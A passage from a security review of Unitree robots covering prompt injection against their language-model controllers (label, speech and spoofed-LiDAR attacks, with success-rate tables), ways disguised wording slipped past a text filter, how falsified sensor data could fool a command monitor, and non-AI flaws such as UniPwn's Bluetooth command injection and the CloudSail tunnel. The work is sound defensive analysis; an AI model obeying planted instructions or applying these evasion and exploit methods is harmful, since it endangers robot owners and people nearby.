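The last of these is probably the most worrying in a laboratory. A person who sees a robot misbehaving will naturally tell it to stop, but that order goes to the same model the attacker has already influenced. This is a good reason to have a way of stopping the robot that bypasses the language model.

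Antipov gives no trial counts, so his account is evidence that these attacks can work on a real Go2 with recent models, but not of how often they do. He also doesn't explain how BT6 connected Gemini to the robot. Unitree advertises GPT for the Go2, so the group may well have built the connection itself, as many laboratories would. A connection that gave the model fewer functions might have led to different results.

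BT6 also examined the Go2's firmware and found a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people, though the name alone does not establish what the skill does. The firmware also contained a command to turn off obstacle avoidance, which Robey and colleagues had already found in 2024 among the functions that GPT-3.5 could call. BT6 concluded that giving the system a combination of roles could disable object detection, and described ways to falsify sensor data.

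BT6 also reported flaws unrelated to language models. It found that an attacker could forge messages during wireless updates, and that faulty access control exposed location data. It also found several routes to remote code execution over the local network, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and ways around some earlier fixes. An attacker could affect the storage used for factory resets, so a reset may not clean a compromised robot.

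### Labels, speech and false laser scans

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) gives run counts, which the account of BT6's work does not, but its tests were only in simulation. The robot was a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research model running ROS 2. Software read the text on an object's label and passed it to a language model, which decided whether the robot should drive to zone A or zone B. The proper label named zone A, and an attack counted as successful if the robot set off for zone B.

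Dorzhiev added the malicious instruction to the label in three ways. One openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Another imitated a message from the system's developer, and the third imitated the formatting markers that separate parts of a prompt. He ran each version 100 times on five models.

| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation markers |
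|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model both failed every time, while two models in between resisted the open override completely. A larger model therefore does not guarantee safety. Dorzhiev suggests that training matters more than size, and that some models have learned to reject familiar phrases about ignoring instructions. The study cannot separate the effects of training and size, because it tested only one model of each size and the models came from different developers.

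The 100 runs are less informative than they sound because Dorzhiev set the models to choose their most likely answer each time. Repeating a prompt therefore mostly repeated the result, and twelve of the fifteen rates are exactly 0 or 100 per cent. He recommends at least 100 runs because DeepSeek's rate was 61 per cent over 100 runs but had been 100 per cent after the first five. However, 15 of those 100 runs failed only because the model's server answered too slowly, and without them the rate is 72 per cent. Testing many more wordings, with fewer repeats of each, would probably reveal more about how a model behaves.

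The robot's design also makes the attack unusually easy. The label is the robot's only source of orders, so anyone who could replace it could write an ordinary order for zone B without having to trick the model. In the CHAI tests, by contrast, the robot had a task from its operator, and the sign competed with that task. RIPA is better evidence about what happens when a developer gives the model text from the surroundings as orders than about whether a model can distinguish such text from its orders.

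Spoken attacks worked at least as well as text on DeepSeek, the only model Dorzhiev tested with speech. He generated each attack in a computer voice and transcribed it with Whisper, a speech-recognition program. Whisper badly garbled the attack that used imitation markers, but enough of the meaning survived for DeepSeek to send the robot to zone B in 29 of 30 runs. The remaining run timed out. Each set of 30 runs reused one transcription of a clean recording, so the results are little guide to how well the attacks would work in a noisy room.

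The LiDAR attack used false distance readings rather than text written by the attacker. LiDAR measures distances with a laser. In RIPA, a program summarised 360 readings as a short description of which of eight directions were clear, then placed it in the system prompt. Dorzhiev published false readings on the robot's ROS 2 network, which lacked authentication. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left. False obstacles all around, or everywhere except straight ahead, made it stop. The robot behaved as the attacker intended in all 90 runs, which used DeepSeek as the model.

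Calling this prompt injection stretches the term, as Dorzhiev partly acknowledges by also calling it "context poisoning". The model mostly responded sensibly to false information, and conventional navigation software given the same readings would also turn away from the nonexistent obstacle. Dorzhiev also points out that an attacker with this access could send movement commands to the robot directly. Falsifying the readings instead would help hide the attack, because the robot's logs would show it reacting properly to an obstacle, and a monitor that checks commands against the model's decisions would detect no mismatch.

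### A filter that depends on familiar wording

Dorzhiev also built a filter for text from labels and speech. It first applies fixed rules, which block any message that names both zones. Messages with suspicious phrases or imitation markers go to a second language model, which judges whether they are malicious. Everything else goes straight to the robot's controlling model.

The filter stopped every attack of the known kinds. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised versions and tried each 30 times against Llama 3.3 70B, and 58 of the 570 attempts sent the robot to zone B. This 10.2 per cent success rate makes the filter look stronger than it is, because all 58 successes came from two wordings. One used synonyms missing from the list of suspicious phrases and worked all 30 times. The other broke up the words with hyphens and worked 28 times. An attacker who tested a few wordings beforehand would use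 one of those two. The filter missed five of the 19 wordings in total, but the controlling model did not carry out the other three.

The fixed rules classified the successful attacks as clean, so the second language model never checked them. The filter could therefore stop only attacks that the rules flagged. In an earlier evaluation with a simplified version of the rules, it let through 52.6 per cent of the disguised attacks.

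Dorzhiev's filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but with so few tests the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate p still reaches 17 per cent, from (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025. This limit applies only to commands like the ones tested, all of which named a single zone. An ordinary laboratory order to carry a sample from one bench to another names two places, and the rule that stopped most of the disguised attacks would presumably block it too. The filter also does not check the LiDAR description.

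Guardrails that check the robot's plan avoid some of this difficulty, because they do not need to recognise the attacker's wording.

### Whether better models will solve it

Three of Dorzhiev's five models date from 2024, as does GPT-4o, and newer models are better at resisting planted instructions. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included rules against revealing secrets or running commands because of anything in an email. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts.

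That result is impressive, but a robot has a harder job than an assistant that reads email. The assistant can treat every email as untrusted and still be useful, while a robot that ignored everything it saw or heard would miss a warning sign on a wet floor or a shout from someone in its path. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with signs, which self-driving cars already struggle to follow. They expect authentication to work only where the people allowed to give instructions form a small, known group. Many laboratories fit that description much better than a public street does, at least when they have no visitors. But the model still has to look at the room, so a rule about who may give orders will help only if the model can apply it to instructions written on a poster.

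### From a sentence to root access

In all these attacks, the harm was limited to what the model could make the robot do, which on one Unitree robot included taking over its computer. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a single spoken or typed sentence to the robot's language-model agent had led to remote code execution with root access. The robot was the G1 humanoid, whose agent uses ChatGPT to turn speech into actions, according to heise's *39C3*.

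The researchers call this prompt injection, but it is also close to a jailbreak because the attacker speaks to the robot just as its user would. The more important mistake is in the software around the G1's model, which let the model's output reach the operating system. The Go2 limited what a manipulated model could do to a fixed list of functions. Ordinary limits on software privileges can prevent access to the operating system even if the model can still be manipulated.

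With root access, an attacker could watch through the G1's camera and use its speaker. The researchers combined the flaw with another in Unitree's cloud management service to take over robots over the internet. Another attack did not need the language model. The G1's handheld remote control used an unencrypted radio link with very weak authentication, which let the researchers take control of other people's robots. Heise reports that Unitree told them only its next generation of hardware could fix this. The researchers also altered the firmware of the cheaper G1 Air to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled.

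The same team gave a stage demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that Qu and Xu, of the security company Darknavy, took over a Unitree humanoid by voice at the GEEKCon hacking contest, then used it to infect other robots. The machine cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), close to the price of a G1. The Shanghai and Hamburg demonstrations may therefore have used the same flaw and should not count as two independent discoveries.

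Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, saw Qu take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first gains control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Qiao does not say that Qu spoke to the robot, and he may not have needed to for this kind of takeover. Qu and colleagues had also found ways to break in through the robots' Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which do not involve a language model.

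## Takeover through the Bluetooth setup channel

A new Go2 has no screen or keyboard, so its owner sends it the laboratory's Wi-Fi password from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). Many household devices work this way, and the difficulty for all of them is that they must accept settings from a phone they have never connected to before. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, showed that Unitree's robots accepted settings from almost anybody. Their exploit, UniPwn, gives anyone within radio range root access to a Go2, B2, G1 or H1.

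### Setup as Unitree designed it

The phone opens the encrypted setup exchange with a greeting meant to show that it is running Unitree's app. If the greeting is correct, the robot records that a valid user has connected and accepts the Wi-Fi details. The phone also chooses whether the robot joins an existing network or creates its own for the phone to join.

The robot applies the settings by running a script, a file of operating-system commands, that restarts the Wi-Fi. The script runs with root access because the change affects the whole computer. Text from an unknown phone therefore reaches a program with full control of the robot, so the robot's security depends heavily on the checks between the phone and the script.

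### What UniPwn exploited

The robots encrypted the messages with AES, a strong cipher, but Unitree had hard-coded the same key into every unit of all four models. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds another humanoid, the R1, to the affected models. Someone who extracted the key from one Go2 could read and forge setup messages for all the other robots. After July 2025, attackers no longer needed to extract the key because Makris had published it on X, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports.

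The robot decrypted the greeting and looked for one fixed word, which was the same for every phone and robot. Anyone with the shared key could encrypt that word, so the greeting added no protection beyond the encryption. AHA!, a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, issued one of the CVE numbers for these flaws and concluded in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that the robots had no authentication beyond the key and the word.

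The last and most serious mistake was that the robot inserted the network name and password into a line of text and passed that line to the shell, the program that interprets operating-system commands. A shell relies on punctuation to separate data from commands. An attacker could therefore send a network name containing punctuation that ended the name early, and the shell would run whatever followed as a command with root access.

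This is command injection, which is much older than prompt injection. In both, text that should only be data reaches an interpreter that can treat it as an instruction. Command injection is much easier to prevent because a shell follows exact rules, so a programmer can make sure it never interprets a network name as a command. Developers have no equally reliable way to stop a language model from treating the text on a poster as an instruction.

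UniPwn has four CVE numbers, two of which cover the same mistake in different scripts.

| Identifier | Flaw |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-60250 | One hard-coded key for all robots |
| CVE-2025-60251 | A fixed word in place of authentication |
| CVE-2025-60017 | Unchecked Wi-Fi details in the script that creates the robot's own network |
| CVE-2025-35027 | Unchecked Wi-Fi details in the script that joins an existing network |

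AHA! points out that the two scripts need separate repairs, so a maker who corrected only one would leave the other open.

The firmware versions listed as tested range from 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 on the Go2 and from 1.30 to 1.4.4 on the G1. The list includes no B2 or H1 versions. The evidence that those two models are vulnerable is that they share firmware with the others and that the UniPwn software supports all four. This evidence is fairly strong, but weaker than the evidence for the Go2 and G1.

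Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless describe the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. In comparing it with the industry average, they say the G1 has no hard-coded secrets, which their own findings contradict. Their praise makes more sense for other parts of the robot, such as its encrypted configuration files, although they also broke one of the two layers of encryption there. If they are right about the rest of the industry, robots that nobody has examined may be less secure.

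The problem was still easy to demonstrate in 2026. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, ran commands on a Unitree quadruped through its Wi-Fi password field. This shows that a vulnerable robot was in use, but Posch does not give its model or firmware version, so it is unclear whether the newest firmware had the flaw.

### Why it took all three mistakes

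If Unitree had used a shared key but required a password chosen by the owner and handled the Wi-Fi details safely, an attacker with the key could still have listened to a setup in progress and learned the Wi-Fi password, as Huang and colleagues did with a Go2. That leak would have been serious, but it would not have given the attacker control of the robot.

If each robot had had its own secret key and only the greeting had been weak, an attacker could not have encrypted the fixed word but could have replayed a recording of the owner's phone sending it. Replay would have worked because the robot used a fixed starting value as well as a fixed key, so the encrypted greeting was the same every time. The attacker would have needed to overhear that particular robot's setup, and could not have composed new messages without the key.

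Command injection alone would have let authenticated owners unlock their own robots by gaining root access, which many owners want. It would still have been a flaw in a shared laboratory, where permission to change the Wi-Fi should not also let a student replace the software that controls the legs.

The researchers found the flaws roughly in order of importance. Makris discovered the injection first, and Konstantin Severov, a third researcher, got it to work. Makris then found the shared key and the weak greeting. These two flaws meant that strangers could use the injection to take over other people's robots, where before only owners could use it on their own.

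Severity scores do not capture this well, because CVSS rates each flaw separately. AHA! estimated CVE-2025-35027 at 7.3 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has some login rights. It calls that assumption "somewhat misleading" because the other flaws give anyone those rights. AHA! also assumed that the attack cannot interrupt the robot's operation, but the best-known demonstration of UniPwn reboots the robot. Changing both assumptions raises the score to 8.8.

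Besides rebooting the robot, the published software can turn on remote login or run any other command. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could set the robot to run a program at startup that sends out data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. The owner would then have trouble removing the attacker even after Unitree released a fix.

### A separate key for each robot, and a cloud that gave it away

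In August 2026 Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the same setup service in the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's write-up at length. By then the robot protected its key much better. A nearby device could still request the key without Bluetooth pairing, the procedure that establishes trust between two devices, but the robot sent it encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The owner's app forwarded the encrypted key to the cloud and received the decrypted key in return.

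This arrangement is safe if the cloud returns a key only to the robot's owner. Laflamme found that it returned the key to any logged-in Unitree account, and anyone could open an account for free. Unitree had stopped using one secret for every robot, but it had also moved access control from the robot to a server that did not check ownership.

With the key, Laflamme could pass the robot's authentication and change its Wi-Fi settings. When given an overlong password, the robot copied text into a settings file without checking it, which let him force the robot to join his hotspot. The key also protected the messages that set up the WebRTC link between the phone and the robot.

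Root access required another flaw, which VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* describes. The setup service received the network name in pieces and collected them in a fixed-size area of memory without checking their total length. When Laflamme sent more than the area could hold, the excess overwrote neighbouring data that determined which function the program would run next, and the program ran his command as root. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses to make such attacks difficult, so he used a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot service, CVE-2026-76639, to find the right address. CVE-2026-76640 covers the memory error and the other weaknesses in the setup service.

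The command ran on the computer that controls the G1's movement. Laflamme warns that an attacker with this access could watch and listen through the robot, alter its perception models, or turn off collision detection.

UniPwn and UniBLEed lead to the same result, but UniBLEed, which works on later firmware, is considerably harder to carry out. UniPwn needs only a Bluetooth device and a key that is now public. UniBLEed, as Laflamme first performed it, needed an internet connection, a Unitree account, a hotspot and a way around the unpredictable addresses. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) lists UniBLEed's severity as 7.5. The combined UniPwn attack has a corrected score of 8.8, which the CVSS formula would lower to 7.5 if the attack's complexity were rated high instead of low.

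Some descriptions of UniBLEed overstate which robots it is known to affect. The title of Laflamme's write-up, which Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) reproduces, refers to root access on "Any Unitree G1". The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect its other robots. UniBLEed may not work on a Go2, but the shared firmware gives laboratories that own one a reason to check.

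VulnCheck's advisory also states that the attack needs no credentials. That was nearly true until July 2026, because a free account was enough. Unitree then added the missing ownership check, so an attacker now needs either an account registered to that robot or a copy of its key. Anyone who collected keys before July may still be able to use them, unless Unitree has changed them. The cloud repair did not remove the memory error, which was in the firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a September firmware release blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

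### Can one robot infect another?

Makris and Finisterre call UniPwn "completely wormable", and the technical argument for this is good. Each robot has a BLE radio and contains the key to all the others. The attack gives the root access needed to install a program that searches for more robots, and the next robot's owner doesn't have to do anything for the attack to work. The robots are also powerful enough to run such a program. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI security agent on a G1's own processor, where it listed the robot's live network connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud servers.

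Makris and Finisterre published tools for attacking a robot from a computer or an Android phone, but they did not describe a test in which one robot infected another. The claim that UniPwn is "wormable" is therefore a well-founded prediction.

Laflamme ran such a test with two G1 robots in one room. It showed that a compromised robot can attack a second one, which UniPwn's developers had not shown. Darknavy's stage demonstration in Shanghai had already used one Unitree humanoid to infect others, so this may not have been the first robot-to-robot takeover. Demonstrating a worm would take at least three robots, because the second, once infected by the first, must infect the third by itself. Novel Bits describes UniBLEed as spreading from robot to robot "indefinitely", but no published test comes close to showing that. The second infection would probably work if the first did, since the robots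 run the same software, but small differences in firmware, network access or memory layout could stop it.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA and AHA! describe CVE-2025-35027 differently because they assessed different things. CISA's assessment, included in the public flaw database GCVE (2025), is that attackers cannot readily automate the flaw. It covers only the injection flaw, which by itself requires an authenticated user. AHA!'s assessment is the relevant one for a laboratory because it covers the whole attack, and it calls the flaw "extremely viral" when combined with the shared key.

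The two attacks would also spread differently. A UniPwn worm would carry everything it needed, so Unitree could stop it only by updating the firmware on every robot, and infected robots might block the update. A UniBLEed worm would have had to get each new robot's key from Unitree's cloud. Unitree was therefore able to break the attack for every G1 at once with one change to its server, and Laflamme confirms that the change stops the method he used. An infected robot without internet access could not have obtained the next key.

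A worm's spread depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected one meets. If an infected robot comes within range of n vulnerable robots on average, and the attack works on each with probability p, the outbreak grows only while n × p is greater than 1. In a laboratory with two robots, n is at most 1 at the start and 0 once both are infected. In a distributor's warehouse or at a robot competition, n could be 20 or more if the robots are switched on. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* makes the similar point that the spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots.

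Unlike most infected computers, a quadruped can also walk within range of others and infect them. AHA! describes a hypothetical attacker who captures a robot that police have sent to a siege, then walks it back towards the others. But Bluetooth range is short and few robots travel between sites, so an outbreak inside one building seems much more likely than one across a country. For a laboratory with only two or three robots, spread from robot to robot hardly matters, because an attacker within range of one can usually reach the others directly with a laptop.

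There is no public report of either attack spreading outside a demonstration. CraftedSignal does not list UniBLEed among the flaws known to have been used in real attacks, and the GCVE assessment records only a proof of concept for UniPwn's injection flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because few laboratories monitor their robots for intruders, and a robot that is secretly sending camera images to an attacker may still walk normally.

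### What a sound setup protocol needs

Makris and Finisterre recommend unique keys for every device, several layers of defence, checks on all user input and regular security testing. This advice and the UniBLEed findings together lead to a fairly simple design that requires no new technology.

Each robot should have its own random secret, which its owner can obtain but a passer-by cannot. A manufacturer could print it as a QR code inside the battery compartment, for the owner to scan with the app. Extracting one robot's secret would then not reveal any other robot's, which would have prevented UniPwn from working across a whole fleet. UniBLEed would still have worked, because the G1 already had its own key and Unitree's cloud disclosed it without adequately checking who was requesting it.

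The phone then has to prove that it has the secret without sending it. In the usual method, challenge and response, the robot sends a new random number N. The phone uses N and the secret K to calculate a short code, r = MAC(K, N), and returns it. The robot does the same calculation and compares the results. Because N is different each time, an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier setup. This would have fixed the replay problem with Unitree's greeting only if each robot also had its own secret, because an attacker who knew the shared key could have answered any challenge.

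The length of the secret matters too. If K were an eight-digit number, an eavesdropper who had recorded one N and its r could use an ordinary computer to try the 100 million possibilities until one matched. A QR code can hold a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. For short codes that people type by hand, cryptographers have developed key-exchange methods that prevent this kind of guessing.

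A robot should also require proof that the person setting it up is standing next to it. For example, it could accept a new phone only for two minutes after someone presses a button on its body. Both UniPwn and UniBLEed begin when an unknown device contacts a robot that its owner may have set up months earlier, so requiring a button press would have blocked both. It would also have prevented most robot-to-robot infection, because an infected Go2 cannot press the button on another one. Turning on Bluetooth's own pairing would have helped less, because its simplest form, intended for devices without screens or keypads, accepts any device that tries to pair.

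Finally, the setup service must treat everything it receives as data. It should pass the network name and password to the Wi-Fi program as separate values, without using a shell, and reject any message over the expected length. Avoiding the shell would have stopped UniPwn's command injection, and the length check would have stopped the memory error in UniBLEed. The part of the service that receives Bluetooth messages should also run without root access, and a small separate program should change the Wi-Fi settings. An attacker who found another error in the Bluetooth part would then control only that part.

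| Safeguard | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret unique to each robot | Stops one extracted key from opening every robot | Already present, but the cloud disclosed it |
| Fresh challenge | Stops replay of a recorded greeting | Little effect, because the attacker has the key |
| Proof of physical presence | Stops an attacker in the corridor | Stops an attacker in the corridor |
| Input treated as data, with its length checked | Stops the route to root access | Stops the route to root access |

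Of the safeguards in the table, only careful input handling would have kept even a legitimate user from gaining root access. With that safeguard alone, strangers could still have used the setup service to move the robot to a hostile Wi-Fi network and attack it from there, and attackers can reach the flaw in the G1's chatbot service over a network. The button keeps out strangers, but in a teaching laboratory dozens of students can walk up to the robot and press it.

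## The manufacturer's cloud and phone app

A Bluetooth attack requires a person or another infected robot within radio range, but an attack through Unitree's cloud services does not. These services connect owners to distant robots, usually through the phone app, so a flaw in the cloud or the app can expose a robot inside a laboratory's private network to someone in another country. The clearest example is the Go1, which Unitree sold with remote-access software that owners had not asked for.

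### A tunnel into private networks

A laboratory's router normally allows outgoing connections to the internet but blocks incoming ones. A remote-access tunnel gets around this block by having a program on the robot open an outgoing connection to a service on the internet, which the router permits just as it permits a browser to open a web page. The service then links the robot to a distant user through this connection, so data can flow both ways. Companies use such tunnels to maintain equipment remotely.

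CloudSail, developed by the Chinese company Zhexi Technology, is a tunnel of this kind. On the Go1, it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer inside the robot. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the program normally started whenever the robot did, the robot's documentation did not mention it, and owners had no chance to accept or decline it. Makris and Finisterre, who later published UniPwn, found it while tinkering with their own Go1s, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

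A single API key, a password that one program presents to another, opened a tunnel to any robot that was online. Through the tunnel, an intruder could open the robot's web page, which included live camera video, without logging in. The Raspberry Pi's remote-login service required a password, but the default was widely known. An intruder who logged in could reach the rest of the laboratory's network.

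Axios describes the cameras as open to anyone who came across the web service, but SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* explains that an attacker needed the key to access the cameras.

The need for a key also explains the flaw's moderate severity score. AHA! first estimated 6.1 out of 10, but the public record in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) lists 6.6, the result of applying the CVSS formula to AHA!'s assumptions. AHA! assumed, among other things, that the attacker already has high privileges. For an attacker who holds a leaked key and needs no other privileges, the formula gives 8.1.

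### Whose robots were connected

CloudSail's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some point, but only two were still active when Makris and Finisterre looked. Axios reports that the researchers tested the flaw on each other's robots, so the two active devices may have been their own. The 1,919 figure is therefore a count of robots exposed since Unitree launched the service in October 2021, rather than of those an attacker could have reached in March 2025.

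Most of the connections came from Chinese internet addresses, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*. A significant number came from universities and companies abroad, including the four North American universities already mentioned. Some robots connected through Starlink, a satellite internet service, which suggests their owners were using them in vehicles or remote places.

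The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day. Unitree cancelled the key on 23 March according to AHA!, or on 24 March according to Unitree, which says it shut down the whole service on 29 March. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* criticises Unitree for reacting more than a year late, because a researcher had raised the matter on X in December 2023. AHA!'s timeline describes that earlier report as an unconfirmed suspicion.

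AHA! still advises owners to disable the program on the robot, since a new key could make the tunnel usable again. Changing the default password is a poor alternative because some of the Go1's own scripts rely on it.

### Backdoor or unfinished feature

TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* reproduces a statement in which Unitree calls the problem a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor. Unitree argues that hackers illegally obtained the management key from the company that provided the tunnel, so the leak had nothing to do with its own security. It describes remote control as a common feature of robots on the market. It also says that the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it, and that production had ended about two years earlier.

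Unitree distinguishes a backdoor from a vulnerability by concealment and intent. It says it concealed nothing, because owners could log in with the default password and find the tunnel program among the robot's files. It also says the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers, and that a service agreement on its tunnel website warned of the risks.

The argument about concealment is weak, because leaving a program where an owner could find it does not inform the owner that it is there. A default password lets intruders log in as well as novices. Being offline by default helps only owners who never connect the robot, and many laboratories need the internet to install software.

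The claim about a stolen key is harder to judge. CyberInsider reports that Makris and Finisterre reverse-engineered the firmware and used a "recovered" key, but it doesn't say where they recovered it. If the key was in the robot's software, Unitree had given a copy to every customer, and blaming the provider would make little sense.

Unitree's account of its intentions is more plausible. The tunnel was a commercial product running under its own name, which would be an odd choice for spying. The researchers also found the remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page, as if Unitree had planned to sell remote control as a service. They wondered whether the page was just an excuse in case somebody noticed the tunnel. They also asked why robots worldwide enrolled automatically. A paid service would only need to enrol paying customers.

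John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, told Axios that this was "an intentional and dangerous breach" of national security. Makris said he could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance backdoor or the cause was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

The Go1 had undisclosed remote access that Unitree, or anyone else with the key, could use without the owner's permission. AHA! classifies this as "hidden functionality", a category that does not depend on motive, and in that sense "backdoor" is a fair word. The evidence does not show that Unitree intended to spy, and OpenCVE's record lists a proof of concept but no real attack. It seems more likely that the remote access was an unfinished and badly secured feature.

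Makris later asked whether Unitree's flaws were deliberate or careless and told IEEE Spectrum that "Both answers are equally bad." A Go1 owner's robot was just as exposed either way, but the difference matters more to someone deciding whether to buy the next model. Auditors can find careless mistakes and a willing maker can repair them, but a maker that wanted secret access would have a reason to hide it better next time.

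### Ten flaws in and around the Go2

Unitree says that the Go2 and its later robots never used CloudSail, but these robots have their own cloud connections. In December 2025, Huang and colleagues published an audit of the Go2's radio links, app, cloud service and hardware.

The researchers captured Bluetooth and network traffic, took the Android app apart to read its code, and watched it run. They altered and repeated requests to Unitree's cloud, scanned the robot for open network services, and probed its USB and debug ports. The table lists their ten findings in the paper's order.

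| Flaw | Main tests | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard-coded key for setup messages | Radio capture, reading the app's code | Reads and forges the messages |
| 2. Predictable greeting | Reading the app's code, replay | Passes as the official app |
| 3. Exposed Wi-Fi details | Radio capture, reading the app's code | Learns the Wi-Fi password |
| 4. App does not check the server's identity | Reading the app's code, interception | Reads and alters traffic to the cloud |
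| 5. Default login password | Port scan, direct login | Logs in from the same network |
| 6. Weaker chat safeguards in Chinese | Similar prompts in two languages | Gets replies refused in English |
| 7. Open control relay on the phone | Forged requests | Drives the robot from another app |
| 8. Ownership based on the serial number | Intercepting cloud requests, Bluetooth replay | Registers an unclaimed robot |
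| 9. Weak check before removing an owner | Replaying cloud requests | Removes the rightful owner |
| 10. Unprotected firmware | Probing the hardware ports | Copies or replaces the firmware over USB |

Huang and colleagues describe all ten flaws as previously undocumented, but Makris and Finisterre had published two of them, the shared Bluetooth key and the fixed greeting, three months earlier. The audit is better understood as confirming those two.

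The Go2's default password is much the same mistake as the Go1's. The Go2 never makes its owner change it, so anyone on the same Wi-Fi network can log in and alter the control software. This may not apply to every Go2, since Laflamme had to use UniPwn to get a login on his. Huang and colleagues do not give the firmware version or edition they tested, and they describe what the attacks did but not how often they worked. The paper is good evidence that the flaws existed, but a laboratory would have to check its own robot for them.

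Huang and colleagues' least developed finding is that the robot refused inappropriate prompts in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unfiltered role-play. They suggest that prompting in Chinese could also produce unsafe movements, but their published example shows only conversation.

### An app that accepts any server

When an app opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a digital document containing the server's name. The app should check that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that the name matches the server it is trying to reach. Without these checks, the app could connect to an impostor even though the connection is encrypted.

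Huang and colleagues found that Unitree's app did not check whether a certificate's name matched the server's, because it had replaced that check with a function that approved every name. They conclude that the app accepts any certificate, though the code they print shows only that the name check is missing. The difference matters little in practice, because even if the app still required a certificate from a recognised authority, an attacker could get a genuine one for their own website and present that.

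The attacker also needs to intercept the phone's traffic, for example by running the Wi-Fi network it uses. They could then read and change everything sent between the app and Unitree's cloud, including the token that keeps the user logged in, the robot's identifiers and the messages that set up a video and control session. The phone does not have to be near the robot, so a researcher who opens the app on hotel Wi-Fi could expose a robot in a locked laboratory.

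Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the same fault on the G1 itself, where the chat service and the video-streaming client both connect without checking the server's certificate. Developers often turn this check off during testing because test servers rarely have proper certificates. Unitree may have forgotten to turn it back on, although the same mistake in three separate programs suggests that nobody was looking for it before release.

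### An open relay on the phone

Unitree's app contains a small web server that passes movement commands and status requests between parts of the app and the robot. It listens only on the phone's internal address, localhost, so other devices on the network cannot contact it directly. Unitree seems to have assumed that only its own app would use the server.

Huang and colleagues found that any other app on the same phone could discover the relay by trying the phone's ports in turn, then send it forged commands. Unitree's app passed these on to the robot without checking their source. Because the Go2's commands have a predictable format and no integrity check, an attacker could easily write valid ones.

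The attack requires a malicious app on the operator's phone, and presumably Unitree's app must also be running and connected to the robot. These conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory where students control the robot from their own phones than in one that reserves a phone for it. The relay could also block other apps by requiring a random code, new for each session and known only to Unitree's app. Huang and colleagues recommend either adding this kind of authentication or removing the relay.

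An attacker can use the phone to reach the robot's computer as well as its controls. Laflamme later showed that tampering with the app's stored data could lead to remote code execution on a Go2 (CVE-2026-27510).

### Ownership that rests on a serial number

During setup, Unitree's cloud registers an unclaimed robot to the first account that submits its serial number, an approach security engineers call trust on first use.

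A serial number identifies a robot but cannot prove that someone has it, because the number never changes and other people can learn it. The Go2 gives its number to any device that completes the Bluetooth greeting, which anyone with the shared key can do. The robot also has no unique secret that the cloud could use to verify it.

According to Huang and colleagues, an attacker could register a new robot before the buyer finishes setting it up, or register a used one after its owner resets it to the unclaimed state, as might happen before a resale or after a repair. An attacker who had noted the serial number during a short visit could register the robot from anywhere after the reset.

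The procedure for giving up ownership was also weak, so even a robot that already had an owner could be taken over. The cloud accepted a request to release the robot if the request carried a valid login token from the app, and it required no proof from the robot itself. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker could remove the rightful owner by replaying an intercepted request or by compromising the app. The attacker could then register the unclaimed robot at once, and could repeat the attack if the owner took it back.

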